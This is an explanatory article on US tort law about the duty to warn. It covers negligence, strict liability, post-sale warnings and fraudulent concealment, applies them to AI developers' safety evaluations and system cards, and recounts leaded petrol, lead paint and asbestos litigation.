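# The legal duty of AI developers to warn of risks they know about

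## What a duty to warn is, and why knowledge matters

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell someone about a danger. A person or company that breaches it may have to pay for the resulting harm. In the United States, the duty comes mainly from tort law, which lets injured people sue those who wronged them. Each state has its own tort law, and judges developed the duty largely in cases about machines, chemicals and medicines. Lawyers now bring the same kind of claim against companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), especially chatbot makers.

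Four separate duties determine what an AI developer must disclose, and to whom, once it learns that its system can hurt people. It may owe its users a warning about the product, much as a ladder maker does. It may have to warn a particular person whom one of its users threatens, an obligation that courts first imposed on psychotherapists. A statute may require it to report dangers or accidents to a government. And it must not deceive anyone about the risks, which sometimes requires it to disclose them. Meeting one duty does not discharge the others, so a developer can file every report a regulator requires and still fail to warn its users.

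An invented case illustrates the rules on product warnings and on deceit, which are the oldest. A company makes an electric heater with a switch that should cut the power when something covers the grille. Before launch, its laboratory drapes towels over 200 heaters. In four, the switch fails and the towel catches fire. The laboratory reports this to the managers, who put the heater on sale anyway. The box is labelled "Safety tested: turns itself off when covered", and the leaflet inside does not mention fire. Ruth buys one, hangs a damp towel on it, and burns her hands when the towel ignites.

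### Negligence and strict liability

Ruth's most familiar claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. It has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The company owed her a duty of care because makers owe one to the people who will foreseeably use their products. It breached that duty if it took less care than a reasonably careful company would have. The breach must have caused her burns, and she must have suffered damage the law compensates, such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain.

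Knowledge matters most at the breach stage. California judges instruct juries from a standard text, CACI, which the state's Judicial Council writes. Under *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, jurors weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm that the maker knew or should have known about against the burden of preventing it. Here the switch failed in two per cent of the tests, a burning towel can kill, and another line in the leaflet costs almost nothing. If a competent laboratory had found no fault, the same leaflet might have been reasonable.

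Under strict product liability, Ruth would have to show that the heater was defective and that the defect hurt her, but not that the company had been careless. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts are free to follow or reject. Its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* divides product defects into manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A heater that leaves the factory with a loose wire has a manufacturing defect, and the company pays even if its inspectors took every possible care.

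Strict liability is much less strict for failures to warn. It makes little sense to blame a company for not mentioning a risk that nobody could have discovered, so California requires proof of actual or constructive knowledge even in a strict liability claim. The law professor Michael Steenson (1998) went further in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, concluding that negligence principles now control failure-to-warn claims, whatever courts call them. In Canada, product liability is based on negligence alone, as the law firm Torys explains in *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*

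### The elements of failure to warn

California allows claims for failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) covers the first, and its *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) covers the second. Each claim has seven elements, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | Strict liability (CACI 1205) | Negligence (CACI 1222) | The heater |
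|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's role | It made, distributed or sold the product | The same | The company made and sold it |
| Knowledge | The risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, at the time of sale | The defendant knew of the danger or reasonably should have known | The managers had the laboratory's report |
| Use | The risk was a substantial danger in intended use or foreseeable misuse | The danger arose in foreseeable use or misuse | People do dry towels on heaters |
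| Hidden danger | Ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk | The defendant knew or should have known that users would not realise the danger | The box promised that the heater would turn itself off |
| Warning | The defendant gave no adequate warning | The same, and a reasonable company would have given one | The leaflet did not mention fire |
| Harm and cause | The claimant suffered harm, and the missing warning was a substantial factor in it | The same | Ruth burned her hands; she must still show that a warning would have mattered |

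The important difference is in the row on warnings. A company that had a sensible reason to omit a warning can defeat a negligence claim, because a prudent seller would have done the same, but that reason does not defeat a strict liability claim. In practice, the strict liability claim is usually broader. In *Trejo v. Johnson & Johnson*, a 2017 case about a medicine, a California appeal court held that the jury's rejection of strict liability for failure to warn also defeated the negligence claim. California lets a claimant put both theories to the jury, while Minnesota, according to Steenson, makes the claimant choose one before the jury begins deliberating.

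Section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) has a single test for both. A product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. Steenson notes that the drafters avoided the language of both negligence and strict liability, though he thinks the question must ultimately be whether the warning was reasonable. Ruth would easily meet this test. One sentence telling buyers never to cover the heater, because the switch can fail, would have removed most of the danger.

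Misuse gives the company only limited protection. Once Ruth has shown that she used the heater in a foreseeable way, the company must prove that misuse caused the injury. Misuse is a complete defence only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause. The duty also extends beyond the buyer. In California, a maker must use reasonable care to warn people it should expect to use the product "or be endangered by its probable use", which could include Ruth's neighbour in the next flat.

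The duty to warn is less demanding for suppliers further up the chain. According to the Judicial Council of California's notes, a manufacturer with no effective way to reach the final consumer may rely on downstream firms to pass on a warning, and makers of safe, versatile components need not become experts on every product that others build from them. AI developers that sell other companies access to a model for building applications will probably invoke those rules. A developer that runs its own chatbot has no downstream company to pass on its warnings.

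### What counts as knowing

Actual knowledge is what the company knew, and constructive knowledge is what the law treats it as knowing because it should have found out. Suppose the heater company had run no tests. In asbestos and drug cases, California courts settled on a standard that treats a manufacturer as having the knowledge of an expert in its field and requires it to keep up with scientific discoveries. If any competent heating engineer knew that switches of this kind stick, the law would treat the company as knowing it too, so refusing to test would give it little protection.

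Constructive knowledge has a limit that matters for new technology. In a strict liability claim, a risk counts as knowable only if the scientific community generally accepted it at the time of sale, so a minority opinion is not enough. In a drug case, *T.H. v. Novartis*, the California Supreme Court also excluded risks that are "merely speculative or conjectural". Where outside science is limited, a claimant may find it hard to prove what a company should have known, and the company's own findings become far more valuable. An internal test that only the maker has seen is much better evidence that a risk was known than that it was knowable.

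Claimants against AI companies plead both actual knowledge of a risk and constructive knowledge, meaning that the company should have known about it. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in Los Angeles in November 2025, the parents of a 23-year-old man who died by suicide sued the maker of ChatGPT. According to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, the strict liability count concerns "known or knowable" dangers of psychological dependency, and the negligence count alleges actual and constructive knowledge that the chatbot's humanlike design encouraged users to substitute it for human support.

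Nobody has to warn of an obvious danger. A comment in the Restatement (Third), which Steenson quotes, reasons that users already know of such risks and that needless warnings lead people to ignore the useful ones. The heater company would argue that everyone knows not to put a towel on a heater. The best reply is that the company itself promised the heater would switch off automatically. If reasonable people could disagree about whether a danger was obvious, the jury decides. An obvious danger doesn't automatically excuse a bad design. Under New Mexico's jury instructions, published on the state's legal database, NMOneSource, an obvious risk ends the duty to warn, but a supplier may still have to design out the risk if users will foreseeably fail to protect themselves.

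### Would a warning have changed anything?

Causation is often the weakest part of a warning claim. Ruth, for example, may never have opened the leaflet. In California she must prove that the missing warning was a substantial factor in her injury, and she loses if she would have hung up the towel even with the warning.

Some states make this easier with the heeding presumption. According to ALFA International (2022), a network of law firms, once the claimant has evidence that a warning was inadequate, the court presumes that she would have followed an adequate one, and the defendant must then produce evidence that she would not have. The presumption grew out of a comment in the older Restatement (Second) that protected sellers by letting those who gave a warning assume that people would read and obey it. Courts then used the same assumption to help claimants whom nobody had warned. In a state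 with the presumption, the heater company would have to find evidence about Ruth, perhaps that she had ignored the same warning on an earlier heater. In a state without it, Ruth must produce evidence that she would have followed the warning, and if the user has died, as in *Shamblin*, the family must show what he would have done.

### Danger that comes to light after the sale

Suppose instead that the laboratory found nothing, and the company learned of the fires from customers' complaints after selling 50,000 heaters. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third), a seller is liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would have warned. A reasonable person would warn if four conditions are met: the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk; it can identify the people to warn and reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk; it can reach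 them with a warning they can act on; and the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In July 2006 Roderick Jenks fell from the back of a golf car at a New Hampshire racetrack and was seriously injured. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had written to the manufacturer, Textron, asking it to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently did not pass the letter on within the company. Textron began to put warnings there in 2008. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the federal district court in New Hampshire predicted that the state's highest court would adopt section 10, and let the claimants present their evidence to a jury. The ruling settled only that the claim could go ahead, but it shows how a single letter that goes no further than the legal department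 can become evidence that a company knew of a risk.

States also differ on the duty to warn after a sale. California allows a separate negligence claim against a maker that learned of a defect after the sale and then failed to recall the product, repair it or warn (Judicial Council of California, *CACI No. 1223. Negligence*, 2025). In New Jersey, later knowledge, actual or constructive, can trigger the duty, according to *After The Sale* by the law firm Riker Danzig. Minnesota limits the duty to special cases.

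A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers would usually find the section 10 conditions easy to meet. It knows who its account holders are, can show them a warning the same day, and continues to supply the product with every conversation. The heater company, by contrast, has to trace 50,000 buyers through shops and warranty cards.

### When silence becomes fraud

Unlike the claims discussed so far, which concern carelessness or defects, fraud requires intent. By default, the law of fraud imposes no general duty to volunteer information, partly because the common law has long been readier to punish people for doing harm than for failing to help. A general duty would also have no clear limit, since every company knows many things that some stranger would like to hear, and such a duty would remove much of the reward for finding things out.

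The exceptions are what matter to a company with a worrying test result. Lawyers in California usually cite *LiMandri v. Judkins*, a 1997 appeal court decision, for four of them, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1901. Concealment* (2025) has the same four:

- The parties have a fiduciary relationship, one of special trust, such as that between a trustee and a beneficiary. Ruth and the heater company have none.
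- The defendant alone knows the fact, and the claimant could not have discovered it. The unpublished laboratory report is a fair example.
- The defendant actively prevents discovery, as the company would if it ordered the report destroyed.
- The defendant tells part of the truth and holds back facts that make the part misleading. "Safety tested" was true of the heater, which is exactly the trouble.

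The last of these is the half-truth rule. The California Supreme Court applied it to defendants who gave a woman reasons for wanting a deed from her but left out the true one. They had no special duty to speak, but someone who does speak "must make a full and fair disclosure". Section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts has a similar list for business transactions, and adds that a person who learns something that makes an earlier statement untrue or misleading must correct it before the deal is done.

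Even if an exception applies, Ruth must also prove that she did not know the fact, that the company meant to deceive her, that she would reasonably have behaved differently had she known, and that the concealment was a substantial factor in her harm. Direct proof of intent is rare, and courts usually infer it from the surrounding facts. To prove that she would have behaved differently, she need only show that she would have learned of the information if the company had disclosed it, and would have acted on it. This is easier to show for a warning on the box than for a paragraph in a technical annex.

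California courts also look for some transaction between a company and the plaintiff before finding a duty to disclose, unless the two have a fiduciary relationship. In *Bigler-Engler v. Breg*, a case about cold injuries from a medical device, the jury found that the manufacturer had intentionally concealed the risk and, as Justia summarises the verdict, awarded $7 million against it in punitive damages. The California Court of Appeal (2016) overturned both the concealment finding and the award. The patient had no dealings with the manufacturer, and the judges did not want every inadequate warning to become a fraud claim.

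Marcus, in *The Duty of Manufacturers to Consumers Under California Fraudulent Concealment Law*, argues that lawyers have read too much into that decision. She points to earlier cases, which it left in place, where courts recognised a duty to consumers who had never dealt with the maker, especially when safety was at stake. The question is unsettled, but it may matter less for chatbots than for heaters bought in a shop, because someone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms, and a contract is a transaction on any reading. A bystander whom that user harms has no such contract with the developer.

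The contract will not necessarily protect the developer either. In *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2024), the California Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Corrigan, that one party to a contract can sue the other for fraudulent concealment if the duty to disclose exists independently of the contract and the deceit exposed the claimant to a risk beyond what the parties reasonably had in mind. The court saw no moral difference between concealment and lying, which California has long treated as "equally blameworthy" forms of fraud (quoted in Holland & Knight, *Commercial Parties, Transactional Lawyers and Litigators Beware*, 2024).

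Knowledge of a risk can also expose a company to punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation to punish the defendant. In California, the claimant must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than applies to the rest of the case. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must also trace the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent. An engineer's forgotten memo would therefore not be enough, but a report that the heater company's directors discussed before they approved the words on the box might be.

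Punitive damages can be several times the compensation for the loss itself. Corrigan describes a case in which Dana supplied the helicopter maker Robinson with clutches that let a pilot keep control after a loss of power. Dana changed how it ground the parts and for 15 months sent certificates falsely stating that they met the approved specification. The clutches' failure rate rose from 0.03 to 9.86 per cent. Nobody was hurt, and Robinson's compensation was a little over $1.5 million, but the jury added $6 million in punitive damages for the deceit.

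### Evaluations, red-teaming and system cards

The results of an AI developer's safety evaluations are comparable to the heater company's laboratory report. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do things that could cause harm. Typically, testers give the model a fixed set of tasks or simulated conversations, score each response against written criteria, and compute a rate. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model can help someone break into a computer network. Others measure conduct, such as how often the model encourages suicide when a user talks about it.

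In red-teaming, staff or hired outsiders work without a fixed script to make the model misbehave before other people do, for example by disguising a forbidden request as fiction or pressing the request over a long conversation. They usually produce a collection of successful attacks. A red-team report is good legal evidence that the developer could foresee a particular misuse, while an evaluation is better evidence of how likely a failure is. Neither shows how many real users have been harmed, because the failure rate in test conversations depends on which conversations the testers chose.

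A system card, or model card, is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and known risks. The developer can use the card as evidence that it disclosed a danger, although a long technical document that few users open may not be an adequate warning to them. The card is also a voluntary statement about safety, so the half-truth rule can apply to it. For example, a card might report safe answers in 99 per cent of short conversations about self-harm when the developer's unpublished tests found many more failures in long ones. The figure would be accurate, but a claimant who had relied on it would have some grounds for a concealment claim.

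## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 1996: a known poison sold with little legal consequence

A company that knows its product is dangerous may still owe nothing to the people it injures, because they need a legal claim that fits their injury. Leaded petrol in the United States is an example. Government scientists warned about it before it went on sale, and within two years the additive was killing the workers who made it. It still stayed on the American market until 1996, and regulation did far more than injury suits to remove it.

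### What the makers knew by 1925

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, who worked at General Motors' research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the uneven burning of petrol that limits an engine's power. Industrial doctors had long known that lead was a poison, but they did not yet know whether the small amounts in exhaust would harm the public.

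*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) uses government archives to trace what the makers heard and when. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He reported several serious poisonings in early production and expected lead dust to linger over busy streets. The official whose division would have run experiments declined to do so because they might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for the data. In December the Surgeon General, who headed the Service, asked the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that was to make the additive, whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that they had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began on 1 February 1923.

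Deaths followed at three plants.

| Plant | Company | Deaths | Other poisonings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayton, Ohio | General Motors | At least 2 | No total; they included Midgley himself |
| Deepwater, New Jersey | DuPont | 4 in an early count, 8 in a report of June 1925 | More than 300 cases in two years |
| Bayway, in Elizabeth, New Jersey | Standard Oil of New Jersey | 5, all in late October 1924 | 35 of the other 44 workers |

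The highest of these counts add up to 15, while Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts the toll at 17 or more. New Jersey's labour commissioner said nobody had told him of any danger at Bayway, and the county prosecutor believed many of the men had not known of it either. One victim's father told reporters that the plant's doctors had assured his son the work would not hurt him, and that his son would otherwise have quit. Many failure-to-warn claims lack such direct evidence that a warning would have prevented the harm.

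The companies blamed careless workers. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to play down the danger, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning.

General Motors expected people to distrust a study it ran alone, so in 1923 it agreed to pay the US Bureau of Mines to run one. The Bureau promised not to give the press progress reports. In 1924 General Motors helped set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive, and Ethyl obtained a contract requiring the Bureau to submit its papers for "comment, criticism, and approval" before publication. The Bureau cleared the fuel just after the last Bayway death.

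The brand name, Ethyl, left out the word "lead", and the Bureau's staff also left it out of their own letters. When the Bureau's chief chemist questioned this, a superintendent explained that letters sometimes leaked to newspapers and that the word was "apt to prejudice somewhat against its use". A 1927 advertisement in *Life* magazine listed the benefits of Ethyl petrol without mentioning lead, which a lawyer today might call a half-truth.

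### Kehoe, Patterson and the burden of proof

After Bayway, New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of Ethyl described the additive as an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted to bar such substances from general use until they were proved harmless. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

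Most of the public health experts thought it unfair to ban the fuel without definite proof of harm, which in practice left its critics to supply that proof. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months the committee studied 252 people, most of them drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds "at present" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease, and it urged Congress to pay for further research. According to Rosner and Markowitz, nobody followed that advice. Ethyl and scientists it employed did the studies that followed, as cigarette makers would later pay for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

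Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati and the industry's scientific consultant, led that work for decades. He found lead in people who lived far from cars and factories, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. He also held that the body excretes lead about as fast as it takes it in, and that nobody is poisoned below about 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. Anyone who wanted lead out of petrol therefore had to show that exhaust had poisoned someone, and such evidence was unlikely to emerge while Kehoe's sponsors paid for most of the research.

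Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had used lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples until he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. In 1965 he argued from geochemical measurements that Americans typically carried about a hundred times as much lead as they would in a natural environment. If so, Kehoe had mistaken a common level for a natural one, and his comparison groups were contaminated too. Patterson had not proved that the common level made people ill, but it was no longer reasonable to presume it safe. The margin was also thin, since by the 1970s the usual range was 10 to 40 micrograms, and the upper end was half of Kehoe's threshold.

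Industry control of research also affects liability. California's test of general scientific acceptance would have protected the additive makers from strict liability while Kehoe's view prevailed. A negligence claim would have been more likely to succeed, because a jury could have asked whether a careful company would have sold the fuel without any data on its exhaust.

### *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*: acting on risk

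In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in steps over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all petrol. It cited a significant risk of harm to people in cities, especially children. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the rule at the agency. One lesson they drew, in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), was that regulators need advice from independent scientists.

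Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside, but the full court reinstated it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The companies had argued that the statute required proof of actual harm, and that lead from petrol had to be considered on its own. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments.

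He began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger", under which a hurricane can endanger a town that it leaves unharmed. Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress had required the agency to find that a pollutant "has an adverse effect" before listing it, which showed that Congress could require actual harm when it wanted to. The House of Representatives had also passed a version requiring specific scientific findings before the agency could restrict an additive on health grounds, but Congress dropped that requirement from the final law.

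Ethyl argued, as a fallback, that harm must at least be probable. Wright answered that danger depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so a regulator may act on a small chance of a grave harm or a larger chance of a lesser one. He relied on a case about asbestos-like mining waste in Lake Superior, in which another appeals court had allowed regulation based on an unproved medical theory because the feared harm was cancer. The evidence about lead was stronger. Wright wrote that an agency that waited for certainty could often only react to harm, not prevent it.

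On the second point, the majority accepted that lead from food, paint and petrol mixes in the blood and that nobody can isolate the effect of one source. They thought Congress had meant the agency to consider total exposure. Petrol produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air and was the easiest source to control.

The ruling concerned a regulator's powers and awarded no damages, but it explains why the EPA could act when injured people could not. Someone who sues for an injury normally has to prove that a particular product caused the harm, which is the same proof the additive makers wanted to require of the EPA.

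Lead was already losing its market because it also ruins catalytic converters, which car makers were fitting to new models to clean the exhaust. A separate EPA rule made refiners supply lead-free petrol for those cars. The agency cut the limit for leaded petrol to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon from 1986, and a federal ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996.

In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues used blood-lead surveys and records of leaded petrol use to estimate the harm to Americans alive in 2015. Their paper, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, estimated that more than 170 million of them had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children, and that lead had lowered the population's combined IQ by about 824 million points. The total is based on average effects across whole generations, so it can't be used to determine how much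 any one person lost.

### Why injury suits rarely worked

At least one jury did award damages over leaded petrol. Five Mississippi women had worked while pregnant in an office building that used to be a petrol station, and they blamed fumes from tanks left in the ground for their children's disabilities. In 2010 a jury awarded them $17 million against Texaco. The company appealed, arguing that no evidence tied it to the children's illnesses (Claims Journal, 2012). The two sides settled on undisclosed terms before the state's highest court ruled (Claims Journal, 2013).

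Unlike those women, a child who breathed exhaust in Chicago in 1965 could not point to one building, one company or a known period of exposure. Several firms made the additive, many refiners blended it, and millions of drivers burned it. The child had probably swallowed lead from paint and food as well. The harm might be a few lost IQ points, which no doctor could distinguish from ordinary variation, and it might go unnoticed until long after the exposure. By then the company might have changed hands, as Ethyl did when General Motors and Standard Oil sold it in 1962. Type Investigations (2000) names the buyer as Albemarle Paper.

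The law on failure to warn was especially ill-suited to leaded petrol. A label on the pump would have reached drivers but not children on the pavement, who could hardly have avoided breathing the exhaust even if they had been warned. A different fuel would have protected them.

Some courts have relaxed the rule that a claimant must identify whose product hurt her. California's Supreme Court adopted market-share liability, under which each maker of an interchangeable product pays in proportion to its sales. Rhode Island's Supreme Court rejected it. Even where market-share liability applies, the claimant must still prove that the product injured her.

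### Lead paint and public nuisance

Lawyers for the victims of lead paint faced many of the same obstacles and tried to avoid them with an older claim, public nuisance. Under the Restatement (Second), as quoted by the law firm Morris Manning & Martin, someone creates a public nuisance by unreasonably interfering with a right that all members of the public share. Governments usually bring the claim, and the usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the hazard or pay for its removal. A government can therefore sue over a whole state's housing without proving which company's paint poisoned each child.

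Rhode Island's attorney general sued makers of lead paint pigment in 1999, alleging public nuisance, failure to warn and concealment. By the time a second jury heard the case, the state had dropped its negligence, strict liability and misrepresentation claims. In 2006 that jury found three companies liable for a public nuisance, the first such verdict in the country. The state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict in 2008, in *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc*. The court accepted that lead had gravely harmed thousands of children, but held that the trial judge should have dismissed the claim at the outset.

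The court gave two reasons. A public right concerns something everyone shares, such as air, water or a highway, whereas each child's right not to be poisoned at home is her own. The companies also did not control the pigment when it did the harm, because by then it was on other people's walls. In a passage quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008), the court added that the proper claim against the maker of a harmful product is a product liability action. That was little help to families who could not tell which company's pigment was on their walls. Leaded petrol might have passed the public-right test more easily, because it polluted the air, but its makers did not control the exhaust either.

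California's courts reached the opposite result for ten cities and counties. In *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld most of a ruling against Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra, the last as successor to the paint maker Fuller. The court held each company liable for helping to create the hazard by promoting lead paint for the insides of homes while knowing the danger, and did not require control. Because it considered such promotion much more serious than a failure to warn, the court required actual rather than constructive knowledge.

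The evidence that the companies knew of the danger was old and mostly circumstantial. Sherwin-Williams's in-house magazine called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison" in 1900. At a 1910 congressional hearing on a bill to put a skull and crossbones on white lead, a lawyer for the leading paint makers opposed the label because it would frighten consumers. In the 1930s a trade association to which all three companies belonged told its members that lead paint was often poisoning children. At its 1937 conference on lead poisoning, the association's head asked attendees not to discuss what they had learned.

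The companies replied that nobody at the time knew how household dust carries lead into children, or that tiny doses do harm. The judges thought it enough that the companies knew of a serious risk to children, even if they did not know the exact route or dose. They also allowed the companies' knowledge to be inferred from what the whole industry knew, reasoning that its leading firms must have heard it too.

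Promotion was harder to prove. The judges discounted many of the hundreds of advertisements in evidence because these concerned exterior paint or did not identify a lead paint. They also rejected the companies' free speech defence. They reasoned that recommending lead paint for interiors implied that it was safe there, so an advertiser who knew otherwise was misleading the public.

The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the hazard. The appeal court limited liability to homes built before 1951 because the evidence did not link the promotion to lead paint in later homes. The California Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal, according to a later update to Neltner (2017), *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals*. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

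According to *Lead Paint As A Public Nuisance In California* (Zeman, 2017), the decision departed from those of appellate courts in every other state that had considered the question. When New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 2007, it quoted another court's warning that nuisance could become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". Local governments have nonetheless continued to bring nuisance claims, including against oil companies over greenhouse gas emissions.

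## Asbestos and medicines, 1965 to the present: what a maker must know and say

Asbestos workers often won their lawsuits, while victims of leaded petrol had little prospect of a case. An insulation worker could usually name the products he had handled, and he had a disease that asbestos causes and ordinary life does not. In lawsuits over asbestos and medicines, American judges worked out how much a maker must find out about its product and whom it must tell.

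### Section 402A

This period began with section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute issued in 1965. Under that section, anyone in the business of selling a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user must pay for the physical harm it causes. The seller is liable even if it took every possible care, and even if the user bought nothing from it.

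Two of the drafters' comments deal with warnings. Under comment j, a product may need a warning on its container to keep it from being unreasonably dangerous, for example if it contains an ingredient to which many people are allergic. The seller must warn if it knows of the ingredient and the danger, or should know through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". The drafters thus made the duty to warn depend on what the seller knew or should have known, under a rule that otherwise imposes liability regardless of fault.

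Comment k covers products that nobody can make safe, such as the rabies vaccine of the time, which often caused serious injuries. Doctors were right to use it because untreated rabies led to a dreadful death. The comment protects the seller of such a product from strict liability only if the seller makes it properly and warns properly of its dangers.

### *Borel*: the expert's knowledge and the duty to test

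Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. At the end of a day's work he blew asbestos dust out of his nostrils by the handful. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 a biopsy showed that he had asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease. The next year surgeons removed his right lung, and doctors found mesothelioma, a cancer. He sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial. A jury found the six remaining manufacturers strictly liable and set damages at about $79,000. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory included Texas, upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), in an opinion by Judge Wisdom.

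The manufacturers' main argument was that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968, and that Borel must have fallen ill well before then, since asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. But a British doctor had described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924, American doctors had reported cases among insulation workers by 1934, and the manufacturers' own expert witness agreed that the disease was common knowledge in the 1930s.

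The manufacturers' best evidence was a 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95 per cent of the men surveyed had worked in the trade for less than ten years, too short a time for most cases to show. The survey report had cautioned that it did not capture years of exposure. A 1965 study by Irving Selikoff and his colleagues examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union and found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and in more than 90 per cent of those with over forty years in the trade.

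Wisdom held each manufacturer to the standard of an expert, so the law presumed that it knew what the published science showed, whatever its managers had actually read. Each also had to test its product, with an effort proportionate to the danger. None of these companies had ever tested how its insulation affected the men who installed it, or checked whether they were breathing more dust than the limit that a body of industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947. A manufacturer could not wait for others "to sound the hue and cry". The duty to test therefore applied even to a company that would prefer no research to exist.

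The court also rejected the manufacturers' argument that warning the workers was a job for the insulation contractors, who bought the product and employed the men. A warning has to be reasonably calculated to reach the people in danger, and the presence of a company in between does not by itself relieve the maker of that duty. The makers might have had a defence if a contractor had deliberately ignored a warning, but they had given none. Wisdom wrote that even if asbestos was useful enough to justify selling it, an insulation worker had the right to decide whether to expose himself to it.

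The remaining issue was causation, on which claims over leaded petrol tended to fail. Nobody could say which company's dust had made Borel ill. But he had used all the defendants' products many times, and each exposure could add to the damage, so the jury could find that each company had caused some of it. Under Texas law each was then liable for the whole amount unless it could prove its share of the harm. Borel had also testified before he died that he "would have gotten out of it" if he had known how dangerous the dust was, which was evidence that a warning would have made a difference.

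### The Sumner Simpson letters

The jury in *Borel* found that none of the companies had been grossly negligent. It had not seen the Sumner Simpson letters, which came to light in other asbestos lawsuits later in the 1970s. Simpson was president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an asbestos manufacturer. In October 1935 he wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, about a trade magazine that wanted to print something on asbestosis. Simpson thought the less anyone said about asbestos the better, and Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible.

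The letters are evidence that two large companies actually knew of the disease and preferred that others not hear of it. They are weaker evidence of what either company then knew about the risk to insulation workers, as opposed to workers in asbestos factories. Still, a claimant with letters like these needs the expert standard much less, because she can argue from what the company knew. She also has a basis for seeking punitive damages.

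### Risks that nobody could have known

*Borel* concerned a danger that the makers could have discovered. Courts then had to decide whether a maker should be liable for failing to warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered at the time of sale. In the state-of-the-art defence, the maker argues that it should not be.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos manufacturers argued that no one knew or could have known that asbestos was dangerous when they sold it. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this defence. According to Environmental Law Reporter's digest, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* (1982), the court said that blame is irrelevant in strict liability, so the law would treat the companies as knowing of the danger whatever the state of science at the time.

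The manufacturers' factual claim was weak in any case. A federal judge in Texas had concluded the year before that the industry could be taken to know of the danger from the mid-1930s. The later ruling spared asbestos claimants from proving that history again at every trial, but its principle could also apply to makers who really had no way of knowing about a danger.

Lederle, which sold the antibiotic Declomycin, may have been such a maker. A patient sued over stained teeth, and Lederle said that the side effect was unknown when it wrote its product literature. Environmental Law Reporter's *Feldman v. Lederle Labs* recounts that doctors began to complain of staining in mid-1963 and that the company added a warning by the end of that year. In 1984 the New Jersey court retreated and allowed a manufacturer to escape liability if it proved that the risk was unknowable. The court put the burden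 of proof on the manufacturer because it was better placed to show what its field knew at the time.

The court did not overrule *Beshada*, so asbestos makers faced a harsher rule than other makers. They argued that this denied them equal protection of the law, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected the argument in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986).

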